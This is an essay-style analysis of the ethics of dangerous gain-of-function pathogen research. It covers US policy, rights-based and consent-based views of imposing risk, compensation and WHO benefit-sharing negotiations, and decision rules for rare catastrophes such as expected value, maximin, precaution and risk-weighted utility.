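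Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter rules for more than a decade, thought the U.S. policy on risky pathogen research could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it. Gronvall believes the people who wrote it meant to discourage all research on infectious disease, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest of a report in Science. Lipsitch's criticism is harder for the government to dismiss because he wants such rules to succeed. A scientist planning a study cannot look up what counts as a significant consequence, and the penalties for guessing wrong are severe.

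The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions, and elsewhere gave departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own implementation guidance. The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October. As of early December 2026, no agency seems to have published its guidance. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed new biosafety rules for all research with biological hazards, but that is a separate policy and still a draft.

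NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps on hold every project that officials have flagged as possible dangerous gain-of-function research until the guidance and the review body are in place. Huxiu counts 40 projects paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries, so the expected benefits of the tuberculosis projects would go largely to the people Charo worried gain-of-function research would leave out. The disease also spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so an accident is far less likely to cause a pandemic than one with influenza. Reviewers who considered who would benefit and who would be exposed to the risk would have had reason to clear these projects early.

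## Do the people at risk have to agree?

Surgeons ask patients for permission before they operate, but virologists did not ask the world's population before they made H5N1 spread between ferrets. Selgelid reports that both critics and defenders of such research want the public to have more say. The simplest principle, that nobody may expose another person to a risk without that person's consent, would forbid driving, since every driver slightly endangers strangers who never agreed to it.

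If people had rights only against harm, however, anyone could risk a stranger's life without doing wrong, as long as the stranger was not harmed. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines that A plays Russian roulette on B, who is asleep. The gun does not fire and B never finds out. B is not harmed, yet most people would think that A wronged B, that a bystander could permissibly have used force to stop A, and that the state may punish A.

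### Rights against risk

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the problem in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he asked how small the chance of a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates anyone's rights. As Hansson explains, Nozick thought that a theory of rights could not supply a threshold below which risks can be ignored. Traditional theories hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since these theories count even very small harms, it seems arbitrary for them to ignore very small probabilities of harm.

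Thresholds also give strange results. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. In Smith's example, A picks a gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires at B. B's risk is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but A still has no right to fire. In an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, A can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming the one neighbour who shares it, or in a river, with a separate 1 in a million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. Under the same threshold, only dumping in the pond infringes anyone's rights, although dumping in the river has a 63 percent chance of harming somebody.

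Nozick relied heavily on compensation. Society can forbid a risky activity, allow it if the people responsible pay those they harm, or allow it if they pay everyone they endanger. Paying only the injured ignores the fear of everyone else who might have been injured, so Nozick thought society could forbid some frightening acts even if the victims would be fully compensated. He also thought that if society bars someone from an ordinary activity, such as a person with epilepsy from driving, it owes them compensation for the loss. His argument from fear applies poorly to laboratory accidents, though, because most people a virus could kill have never heard of the experiment.

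McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that imposing any risk of harm, however small, infringes a right, but denies that this makes every risky act wrong. The argument builds on the work of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who doubted that people have so broad a right. Suppose a man will die unless he takes a little of a drug that belongs to a neighbour who is away. He may take it, but he must compensate the neighbour afterwards, which makes sense only if he infringed a right. So infringing a right is sometimes permissible, provided the good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. The man would have been wrong to take the drug merely for pleasure, or if the neighbour had needed it to survive.

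McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. Ordinary driving burdens each pedestrian so little that a pleasant outing justifies it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. Hardly any reason would normally be good enough to expose somebody to high levels of radiation.

On this account the river is worse than the pond because it involves a million infringements instead of one. The account also counts against the version of the invented programme that exposed 5 billion people. Ex ante contractualism, which compares one person's complaint with another's, permitted that version, but McCarthy can count 5 billion infringements. Counting them means adding up tiny burdens on separate people, which opponents of aggregation reject. McCarthy also leaves open how much good is enough.

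Smith objects that McCarthy's view makes it too easy to justify infringing rights. Making toast carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If that infringes the neighbour's rights, then wanting toast is a good enough reason to infringe them. McCarthy says low-risk Russian roulette is still wrong because the player intends to impose a risk. Smith replies by imagining a man with a broken toaster who plays low-risk roulette on someone because he has been promised toast for doing it. The man wants only the toast, yet he behaves hardly any better than a player who wants to impose the risk.

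Smith's own proposal is to judge risks by how normal the harm would be as well as how probable it is. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A toaster fire would need one, such as faulty wiring. A loaded gun firing when A pulls the trigger would not, no matter how many empty guns A could have picked instead. This test is less clear for laboratories. An escape from one careful experiment would need an explanation, such as an unnoticed infection, but some such infections are to be expected over thousands of laboratory-years.

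Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that banning too many risks would violate the rights of the people who act, just as permitting too many would violate the rights of the people exposed. Some risks are therefore acceptable by default, including risks of minor, passing harm, such as giving a colleague a cold, and of damage that the person responsible can fully repay. Someone may drink coffee over a borrowed book if they can buy the owner another copy, but not over a signed first edition. Steigleder also accepts deadly risks to single individuals if the person acting can control them by taking care, such as those from driving.

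That may be too generous to drivers, who kill more than 7,000 pedestrians a year in the United States, not always through carelessness. Fouchier also appeals to control in defending the ferret experiments, but Steigleder's default does not cover them. Steigleder forbids risks that look controllable but could harm a great many people, unless there is a sufficient reason, such as the informed consent of those exposed or a more important right at stake.

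### Hansson's rule

Hansson also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, and asks what can override it. To answer this, he tests five rules in turn. The table applies them to three of his cases, assuming that total benefits exceed total risks in each. In the first, everybody drives and so endangers everybody else. In the second, you live near a factory whose product you never use. The people who buy it live near a distant factory, and bear the risks of making a product that you do use. In the third, lower-class workers do dangerous jobs that mostly benefit a protected upper class, and are only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

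| Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if… | Drivers | Two factories | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | No | No | No |
| that person benefits more, or several people share the same risk and the arrangement benefits that person | Yes | No | No |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
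| it belongs to an equitable system of that kind | Yes | Yes | No |

Hansson adopts the last rule. Officials must then show that it is acceptable to expose a particular person to a risk, whereas netting requires them to show that the risk is worth taking.

Steigleder doubts that exchanges of risk can justify driving. Pedestrians and cyclists who never drive do not impose the same risk in return, and it is hard to tell whether all the different risks that people impose on one another balance out.

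It is also hard to decide what counts as the system. A villager who will never receive an H5N1 vaccine gains nothing from the ferret experiments alone, but has gained a great deal from science as a whole, which eradicated smallpox and produced the measles vaccine. Defenders of the experiments will cite those wider benefits. Critics seem to have the better case in considering only the experiments, because smallpox eradication did not depend on anyone making viruses more transmissible, so the villager could have the benefits of science without this particular risk.

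Selgelid objects that the rule is too strict if it has no exceptions. Rich people benefit more from science than poor people do, so on a strict reading all the risks of scientific research might be unacceptable, even if the research greatly helps the vast majority of those exposed. Selgelid proposes a version in which imposing a risk is acceptable "to the degree that" it belongs to an equitable system that benefits the people exposed.

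This version makes it easier to compare two forms of the same programme. If a laboratory's funders promised free vaccines to the poorest countries, the research would become more acceptable, even if the arrangement were still not fully fair. But Selgelid does not set a minimum, so a system that benefited 99 percent of the world's 8 billion people could pass while the other 80 million bore its risks without benefiting.

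### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

Surgeons ask for actual consent, meaning that the patient understands the risk and agrees to it. Hansson points out that if everybody had to consent to every risk, you could veto my driving and I could veto your coal fire, until nobody could do anything. Somebody would almost certainly veto a risk to the whole world, since even one refusal per million people would mean 8,000 refusals. Roughly a quarter of the people asked would be children under 15.

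Imposing a risk on people can still be wrong even if they agree to it. Steigleder compares a patient who accepts a dangerous operation because the alternative is death with a worker who accepts dangerous chemicals because the alternative is unemployment. The surgeon did not cause the patient's illness, but the employer could make the work safer and is exploiting the worker's need. A poor country that accepted a risky laboratory in return for vaccines would be in the worker's position if the funders could easily have supplied the vaccines without the laboratory.

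Tacit consent is inferred from what people do. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied that a poor peasant who cannot afford to leave has not chosen to stay, any more than a man carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Analysts make a similar inference when they estimate the value of a statistical life from the wages of dangerous jobs. We cannot infer consent to an experiment with a pandemic virus in this way, because most people do not know that the experiment is happening and no country is beyond the reach of an outbreak.

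Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson objects that people follow different rules when they choose under risk, so there may be no single choice they would all agree to. In Selgelid's invented example, Harsanyi's impartial observer would allow the H5N1 research because it lowers expected deaths. Someone who wanted to make the worst outcome as mild as possible would refuse, because the worst outcome is 2.5 billion deaths with the research and 100 million without it. Hansson adds that if everybody followed the same rule, the rule would settle the question, so the agreement would add nothing.

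The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. Even if I would have sold you my car yesterday for a fair price, you may not take it today and leave the money. An argument from hypothetical consent can show that imposing a risk was reasonable, but the people exposed to it have still not agreed.

### Research ethics and bystanders

Consent matters most in the rules for research on human subjects. The Nuremberg Code begins by requiring the subject's voluntary consent, and it lets subjects leave an experiment at any time. Under the Belmont Report, researchers should respect people's choices, weigh benefits against risks, and share both fairly. These rules protect people who enrol in a study, but in 2015 Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson argued that some of them should also protect everyone else an experiment endangers. By Selgelid's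 account, their proposal would allow research only if it benefits society, no safer method would bring the same benefits, and the expected benefits exceed the expected risks.

Their argument is quite strong, since it would be odd to owe less protection to people who never agreed to a risk than to volunteers who did. Trials on human subjects can also endanger outsiders. In the 2000s the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argued that research ethics had neglected bystanders, such as people who might catch a modified virus from a trial participant. In 2018 Nir Eyal, Lipsitch and colleagues proposed a procedure for reviewing studies that put nonparticipants at risk. In some HIV trials, for example, participants stop their medication so researchers can see whether the virus returns, and if it does, the participants can infect their partners. In 2017 an ethics panel convened by US agencies advised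 against deliberately infecting volunteers with Zika for the time being, partly because the volunteers could pass the virus to sexual partners and so harm a fetus.

Researchers could find most bystanders of such trials. They can warn a participant's partner, offer preventive drugs, and even ask for the partner's consent. They can do none of this for the billions of people an escaped influenza virus could infect.

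Applying the Nuremberg Code in full to outsiders would forbid any experiment that could start a pandemic, and probably much ordinary infectious disease research. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson therefore extend the Code's rules about benefits and risks to outsiders but cannot extend its rule about consent. The remaining rules amount to netting benefits against risks, with a duty to use the safest method. Selgelid suggests replacing individual consent with community consent or democratic decisions.

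The duty to use the safest method would matter most in practice. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticises the version in the 2017 US framework for overlooking that different experiments can promote the same values. For example, a project to speed up influenza vaccine production could not show whether H5N1 can spread between ferrets, but it might save as many lives as an experiment that could. If reviewers ask only whether a safer method would answer the same scientific question, defenders of a risky experiment can almost always say that none would.

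### Asking the public

Selgelid favours deliberative democracy, in which members of the public hear the evidence and discuss it before officials decide. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried something like this in 1976, when its council halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT that combined DNA from different organisms. A board of non-expert residents studied the question for several months, then recommended that the work go ahead with more safeguards than NIH required. An NIH committee also reviewed difficult gene therapy trials in public for many years. Selgelid suggests that NSABB could do something similar for gain-of-function research, but warns that public review could spread dangerous information.

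The residents of Cambridge were deciding about a risk they believed was largely their own. But when a virus can spread around the world, a laboratory's neighbours bear only slightly more of the risk than anyone else. Even a national vote in the United States would represent only about 4 percent of the people exposed. Calls for public agreement before anyone builds superintelligence raise the same question about which public should decide. Voting also fails to protect the minority who vote no, because they can't reverse a pandemic at the next election as they might a tax.

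Selgelid also compares imposing a risk with quarantine, since both limit people's freedom for the sake of public health. Writers on public health ethics would let a government confine people only if the evidence shows that confinement works, no gentler measure would do, and those confined are compensated and can appeal. A villager exposed to a foreign laboratory's virus has nobody to appeal to. Some of these writers also want a stricter standard when those affected are among the worst off.

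Agreement between countries would include far more of the people at risk, but only through their governments, some of which do not represent them. It also raises Hansson's veto problem again between states. If every country could block a project, almost nothing controversial would go ahead, but if a majority were enough, people in the outvoted countries would still face the risk. Selgelid avoids choosing between these rules by treating international acceptance as a matter of degree.

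People not yet born can't take part in any of these procedures. Some governments appoint someone to speak for them. Wales, for example, has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but not overrule them. A commissioner can argue for the interests of future people but has no way to learn which risks they would accept.

### Compensation

On McCarthy's account, somebody who infringes a right by imposing a risk may have to compensate those harmed. The vaccine injury schemes show that this can work when injuries are few and the payer has enough money. In the United States, nuclear operators share an insurance pool of about $16 billion, which would cover roughly 1,100 deaths at $14.2 million each. A laboratory with assets of $1 billion could pay for about 70. It can't lose more than its assets, so it has no more financial reason to prevent an accident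 that would kill 100 million people than one that would kill 100.

Steigleder thinks full compensation is realistic only for property damage, and not always then, since nobody can replace a family keepsake. After a death, the money goes to relatives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no relatives, no courts and nobody to pay. Kumar's condition for allowing flights over people's homes, a promise to compensate victims afterwards, would then be worthless, even though the harm would be the greatest possible.

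Paying people in advance avoids part of this problem. By Gryphon's estimates, accidents in American gain-of-function research would cause between 80 and 80,000 expected deaths a year. If 8 billion people shared this risk equally, each would have between a 1 in 100 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this way each year. At the American value of a statistical life, compensation would be between 14 cents and $142 per person a year, or between $1.1 billion and $1.1 trillion in total.

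At the lower figure, sending the money might cost more than the amount sent. The recipients could not refuse the deal, so paying them would still not amount to consent. The price is also meant for small, separate risks and does not account for the possibility that a person's family, city and country would die with them. Nobody can pay people who have not been born.

### Sharing the benefits

People who impose a risk can share what the research produces instead of paying money. This comes closest to meeting Hansson's rule, because the exposure might then work to the advantage of everyone at risk. Governments have negotiated over a related exchange since 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that most Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework under which companies that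 use the influenza samples promise part of their pandemic vaccine or make other contributions. Fouchier's team built its ferret virus from a strain found in Indonesia in 2005, so Indonesia supplied the starting material for an experiment that put its people at risk.

The Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend the exchange to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it free. In return, countries would quickly share pathogens and their genetic sequences. An annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) is meant to set out the details, and the agreement can't open for signature until governments adopt that annex.

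*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026), a report from the Geneva office of a German political foundation, says that negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline to agree on the annex and received another year. In July they considered two rival plans, one from a group of African countries and one from the European Union. Both plans include binding contracts, but they differ over who holds the samples and data and when a company's duty to share begins. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave WHO to bargain with each manufacturer.

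Developing countries pressed for binding contracts when talks resumed on 14 September (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). That round ended without consensus, and even the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential was still under discussion (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*). The countries now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

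Some supporters of sharing think the exchange is badly designed. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, argues that access to pathogens gives poor countries little leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere and it may be impractical to trace who used which sample. Love would impose the duty to share when a government authorises a product for sale. This would be easier to enforce, but the governments with the largest markets have the most power over manufacturers, and they would have to use it on behalf of other countries' citizens.

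Even a finished annex would leave many people out. Twenty percent of the first billion doses would give two doses each to 100 million people, less than half the population of Nigeria. Many others would die before any vaccine was ready. The United States, which funded the ferret experiments, left WHO in January 2026 and would not be bound by the annex.

The annex also would not tie benefits to the risks of research, because countries would receive vaccines based on need, whether or not a laboratory had caused the outbreak. The draft definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential does not mention its origin, so it could cover a strain that escaped from a laboratory, although negotiators were still discussing whether to exclude influenza. But the annex would give exposed countries no say over which experiments go ahead.

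## When does expected value mislead about rare catastrophes?

Even if every country had a say over dangerous experiments, their representatives would still need a way to compare a likely benefit with an unlikely disaster. Netting means comparing them by expected value, and Selgelid's hypothetical choice about H5N1 research shows how much the result can depend on the least likely outcomes. In the table, "release" covers both accidents and deliberate misuse.

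| Outcome | Deaths | Chance without the research | Chance with it | Expected deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pandemic | 0 | 90% | 88.9% | 0 |
| Natural pandemic, no better control measures | 100 million | 10% | 5% | 5,000,000 |
| Natural pandemic, better control measures | 40 million | 0% | 5% | 2,000,000 |
| Release of a strain like a natural one, no better measures | 100 million | 0% | 0.6% | 600,000 |
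| Release of a strain like a natural one, better measures | 40 million | 0% | 0.4% | 160,000 |
| Release of a worse strain, no better measures | 2.5 billion | 0% | 0.06% | 1,500,000 |
| Release of a worse strain, better measures | 1 billion | 0% | 0.04% | 400,000 |

The research would lower expected deaths from 10,000,000 to 9,660,000. It would raise the chance of a pandemic from 10 to 11.1 percent, but lower the chance of one that kills at least 100 million people from 10 to 5.7 percent. It would also create a 0.1 percent chance that a billion or more people die, which cannot happen in the example if nobody does the research.

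Small changes in the estimates would reverse the result. The difference of 340,000 lives equals, in expected value, a 0.0136 percent chance of 2.5 billion deaths, so refraining becomes the better choice if the chance of the worst outcome is 0.074 percent instead of 0.06 percent. It also becomes the better choice if the worst strain would kill 3.1 billion people instead of 2.5 billion, or if the chance of finding better control measures for a natural pandemic is 44 percent instead of 50 percent.

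Someone may distrust an expected value calculation about a rare catastrophe because the probabilities may be wrong, because caution may be reasonable even if they are right, or because the method may give too much weight to remote possibilities. Rules that simply avoid the worst outcome address all three concerns, but they have serious faults.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, so someone who follows it would not do the research.

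Selgelid objects that maximin ignores what people give up, how likely the worst outcomes are, and how much those outcomes differ. Maximin would still forbid the research if the chance of the worst outcome were one in a trillion, or if that outcome killed just one more person than a natural pandemic would. The verdict also depends on which remote possibilities officials consider. If they allowed for a one-in-a-billion chance of a natural strain that kills 2.5 billion people, the worst outcomes would be equal. Maximin would then give no reason to forbid the research, although the danger had hardly changed.

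Maximin is more attractive when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers whether regulators should use maximin in such cases. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense mainly when the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable outcomes. Selgelid's example would fail the second of these conditions even if all the probabilities were unknown, because the research might save 60 million people in a natural pandemic.

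Another response to ignorance is to treat all outcomes as equally likely, an assumption Sunstein calls arbitrary. On that assumption, refraining averages 50 million deaths and proceeding averages 540 million. But the difference comes mostly from how Selgelid divided the possibilities, with seven outcomes for one option and two for the other.

Officials often have partial knowledge of a probability. If they trusted the other figures, they could still conclude that proceeding would result in fewer expected deaths if they knew only that the chance of the worst outcome was below 0.07 percent, but not if they knew only that it was between 0.01 and 1 percent. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when officials can put bounds on the uncertainty, and thinks that complete ignorance about probabilities is rare in regulation.

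The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak one, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to this form, but it doesn't settle whether to fund the H5N1 research. Strong forms forbid an activity unless someone can show that it is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes part of precaution's appeal to cases in which governments ignored early warnings and serious damage followed.

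Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, replies that the strong form of the principle is paralysing, because doing nothing is dangerous too. In the influenza example, refusing the research leaves a 10 percent chance of 100 million deaths, so the strong form would forbid both doing the research and refusing it. A ban on genetically modified crops might likewise prevent an ecological disaster or cause a famine.

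A threshold can remove the contradiction. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends precautions against catastrophes, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. According to Selgelid, Sunstein also requires that the catastrophe be more than a remote theoretical possibility. But the result can depend on the threshold chosen. If a 0.1 percent chance is enough to count, the principle forbids only the research when a catastrophe means at least a billion deaths, but it again forbids both options when a catastrophe means at least 100 million.

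### Errors in the calculation

An estimate of a very small probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the report's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

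A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. Careful physicists can make serious mistakes too. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test in the Marshall Islands to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

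Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One study put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven in New York State would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one was wrong was 0.3 percent. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The study had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a universe in which their own planet had been destroyed. After correcting the flaw, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, but the collider had already run for five years on the faulty argument.

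The same reasoning applies to Fouchier's estimate that his laboratory had a 3 in 100 billion chance a year of causing a pandemic. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his calculation is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the low end of his critics' range. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate. The research might still be worth doing at that level of risk, but we could not decide that from Fouchier's figure alone.

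Doubt about an argument could lower an estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues also answer the worry that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Research that deliberately makes a virus more contagious is different from dropping a pencil because it has an obvious way of causing a disaster.

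Independent arguments reduce the problem. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they probably could not lose their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario would require. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before the collider became dangerous. Fouchier instead multiplies his seven steps together to get one number, so an error in any large step changes the result.

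Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers uncertainty about how quickly outcomes become less likely as they get worse. Suppose a pandemic that kills a million people has a 1 in 100 chance, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes the event only five times less likely. Pandemics that kill 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion people then contribute 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 expected deaths. The largest event contributes more than all the others combined, so the total depends mostly on the largest death toll the analyst includes.

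A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman's model measures how much people should give up today to provide one extra, certain unit of consumption in the distant future:

E[M] = β × E[exp(−ηY)]

Here Y is the growth of consumption between now and then (in logarithms), β is the weight on the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Very negative values of Y represent catastrophes. If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, the result is finite. But if we must estimate the spread from limited observations, Y has a fat tail. The term exp(−ηY) then rises exponentially as catastrophes get worse, while their probability falls only as a power of their size, so the result is infinite. The model therefore implies that people should give up any amount of consumption today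 for that one certain unit.

Economists call this result the dismal theorem. Weitzman gets a finite answer by assigning a value to the survival of civilisation, much as agencies assign one to a statistical life. The conclusion then depends heavily on that value, which nobody has measured. His illustration gave a 5 percent chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", and climate scientists have since narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

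The climate economist Nordhaus (2010) points out that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* sorts the criticisms into three groups, which dispute its relevance to cost-benefit analysis, the assumption of fat tails, and the behaviour of the utility function. The last criticism looks strong, because the infinite price comes from assuming that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as people approach destitution. Expected deaths from a pandemic can't be infinite, since only about 8 billion people are alive, but the analyst still has to choose the largest death toll to include, as Selgelid did with 2.5 billion.

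### Caution when the probabilities are right

Suppose that every probability in Selgelid's table is exactly right. There are still two ways to defend caution.

One argument is that a death toll understates how bad a disaster is. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, notes that expected utility theory can make a small chance of disaster the most important consideration, depending on a moral judgment about how bad the disaster would be. A pandemic that killed 2.5 billion people might also destroy the hospitals, farms and governments that the survivors relied on. Suppose a disaster that kills ten times as many people is 12.6 times as bad, so that badness rises with deaths to the power 1.1. If 100 million deaths count as 1, refraining has an expected badness of 0.100 and proceeding 0.101. This slight adjustment reverses the decision, and the Dutch rule on hazardous plants gives large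 accidents far more extra weight than this.

The other defence is that people may reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight because they are bad, whatever their size. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) compares a law career that will almost certainly be fairly good with a music career that has a 10 percent chance of being ten times better. The careers have nearly the same expected value. Each person has only one life in which to have a career, and Buchak thinks that playing safe is no less rational than taking the chance.

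Buchak's theory adds a risk function, r, to the usual probabilities and values. For an option with two outcomes,

risk-weighted value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the chance of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², better outcomes get less weight. Without the research, there is a 0.9 chance of no deaths and r(0.9) = 0.81, so the risk-weighted toll is 100 million × (1 − 0.81), or 19 million deaths. With more than two outcomes, each further improvement is multiplied by r of the chance of doing at least that well.

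| Risk function | Weight on the worse half of outcomes | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (expected value) | 50% | 10.0 million | 9.7 million |
| p² | 75% | 19.0 million | 18.6 million |
| p^2.6 | 84% | 24.0 million | 23.7 million |
| p⁴ | 94% | 34.4 million | 34.8 million |

Caution changes the answer less than one might expect, because refraining is also risky. With r(p) = p², the weight on the worst outcome doubles from 0.06 to 0.12 percent, but the weight on a natural pandemic without the research also rises, from 10 to 19 percent. Refraining is better only for someone who gives the worse half of outcomes more than about nine times the weight of the better half. Buchak tentatively suggests that five times, as in the third row, is close to the limit of what is reasonable. At that limit the research is still slightly better, but increasing the chance of the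 worst outcome by only 0.004 percentage points would reverse the result. Buchak regards maximin as unreasonable because it puts all the weight on the worst outcome.

In *Rational risk-aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) agree that expected utility theory rules out reasonable preferences, but object that Buchak's risk-weighted theory violates an axiom called Betweenness. The axiom says that someone who is indifferent between two options should not mind if a coin toss decides between them. With r(p) = p², a certain gain of 1 and a 50 percent chance of 4 are equally good. A coin toss between them gives a 25 percent chance of 4, a 50 percent chance of 1 and a 25 percent chance of nothing, which is worth only 0.75. Under the theory, one should therefore give up some value to avoid a coin toss between two equally good options.

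### Whose attitude to risk?

When people differ in how cautious they are, someone choosing for others has to decide whose attitude to use. Buchak proposes using the other person's attitude if we know it, and otherwise assuming they are as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. She compares this with a carpool driver who finds the back seat belts broken. The driver should ask the passengers before driving with broken belts, but doesn't need their permission to repair the belts and be late, even if everyone would have preferred to leave on time.

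Buchak applies the principle to an invented climate policy. Unrestricted emissions bring a 5 percent chance of 6°C of warming, which is worth −10,000 to future people and −1,000 to present people, and otherwise bring benefits worth 500 to everybody. Limits on emissions cut the chance of such warming to 1 percent but remove the benefits. By expected value, both groups prefer no limits, which are worth −25 to future people, compared with −100 for limits. With r(p) = p^2.5, future people prefer limits, which are worth about −250 to them, compared with about −760 for no limits, while present people still prefer no limits. We don't know how cautious future people will be, so Buchak would assume that they prefer limits. She would let their preference prevail because they are at least as numerous as present people and have more at stake.

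This seems right when the exposed people lose little from caution, and harder to accept when they would lose a great deal. A person who ends up in a bad outcome could complain that we took a risk on their behalf, but someone dying in a natural pandemic could complain just as fairly that we refused research that might have saved them. Buchak acknowledges the asymmetry between the two complaints and says she doesn't know why it exists.

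In the influenza example, attitudes to risk also matter only for people who would benefit from better control measures. For a country that would never receive them, the research would raise the chance of an uncontrolled pandemic from 10 to 11.1 percent, including a 0.1 percent chance of the worse strain. Proceeding is therefore worse for that country whether its people are cautious or adventurous. Their objection is to how the gains and risks are distributed.

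### Very small chances of enormous stakes

Expected value raises a different problem when the stakes have no natural limit. Human extinction would end all present lives and prevent all later ones. If 10 billion people would otherwise be born every century for a billion years, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives. For someone who counted those lives as fully as present ones, the influenza question would depend on whether the research changed the chance of extinction by as little as 4 in a trillion. That change would be worth 400,000 lives, more than the difference between the two options. Nobody can estimate a change that small, or even say whether the research would raise or lower the chance.

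In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that we should give up any finite amount of value for a tiny chance of a large enough gain, or to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough loss. Harris's *Summary* of work by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson compares two uses of £1,500. Spending it on mosquito nets would very probably save a life. Spending it on a project to simulate brains on computers, so that valuable lives could continue indefinitely, could have a far higher expected value, even though the project would almost certainly fail.

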